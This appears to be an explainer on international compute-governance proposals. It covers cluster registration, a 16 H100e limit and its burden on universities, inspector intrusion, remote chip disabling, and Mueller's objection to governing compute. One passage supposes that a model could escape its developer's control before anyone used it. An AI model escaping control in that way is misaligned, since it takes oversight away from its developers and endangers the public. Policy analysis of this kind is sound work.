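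*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that requiring owners to register large sites is not enough, because training no longer has to happen in one place. It recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, protecting or rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters.

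The MIRI draft already includes versions of all four. Memory is a useful second measure because training a large model requires a lot of it. It is also expensive, and Kryś and colleagues note that fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. He argues that these methods don't have to be impossible to defeat, because AI inspectors could aim to make cheating detectable, as international nuclear inspectors do.

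### Small users

A limit of 16 H100e could burden people who pose no danger. Scher and colleagues reply that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that very few individuals own so many. A few old game consoles would not exceed the limit. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data center but could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The technical body could also grant exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

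The reply is convincing for hobbyists but less so for universities and small companies. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which fit in one server, equal about 18 H100e. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least that many, so each would have owned a cluster that the treaty covers. The number of affected owners would also grow as chips improved. If chips keep becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $135,000 in 2030.

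### Intrusion and concentrated power

Inspectors would see the code and data for every monitored run, which could include trade secrets and medical records. The draft would require a log of their access and forbid them from removing data or storage devices. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. Even so, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers.

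They argue that doing nothing carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. These precedents show that such controls are possible, but the case for accepting the surveillance depends on how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

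Some proposals would let an authority disable chips remotely, which gives countries outside the leading pair another reason to object. Ansari expects many governments to refuse to give anyone that power over their computers. Requiring several countries to agree before a shutdown would reduce the problem, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Compute as a general capability

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to governing AI by limiting computing power. He argues that AI is a set of applications of ordinary networked computing, and that nobody can govern computing power as a general capability without controlling computing itself. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

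Supporters of compute limits can reply that the most capable models still need thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few manufacturers. Low-communication training doesn't reduce that number. A government can therefore monitor the largest clusters without watching everyone's computer. Regulating uses would also come too late if a model escaped its developer's control before anyone used it.

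This reply is strongest for rules that cover only very large clusters, and Mueller's objection has more force against a limit of 16 H100e. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft covers any cluster above the limit that its owner could configure for AI. They list "every supercomputer" as an example, which would include machines used only to forecast the weather. They also say that if methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They think monitoring those computers would be wrong, and the ban on research is meant to make it unnecessary.
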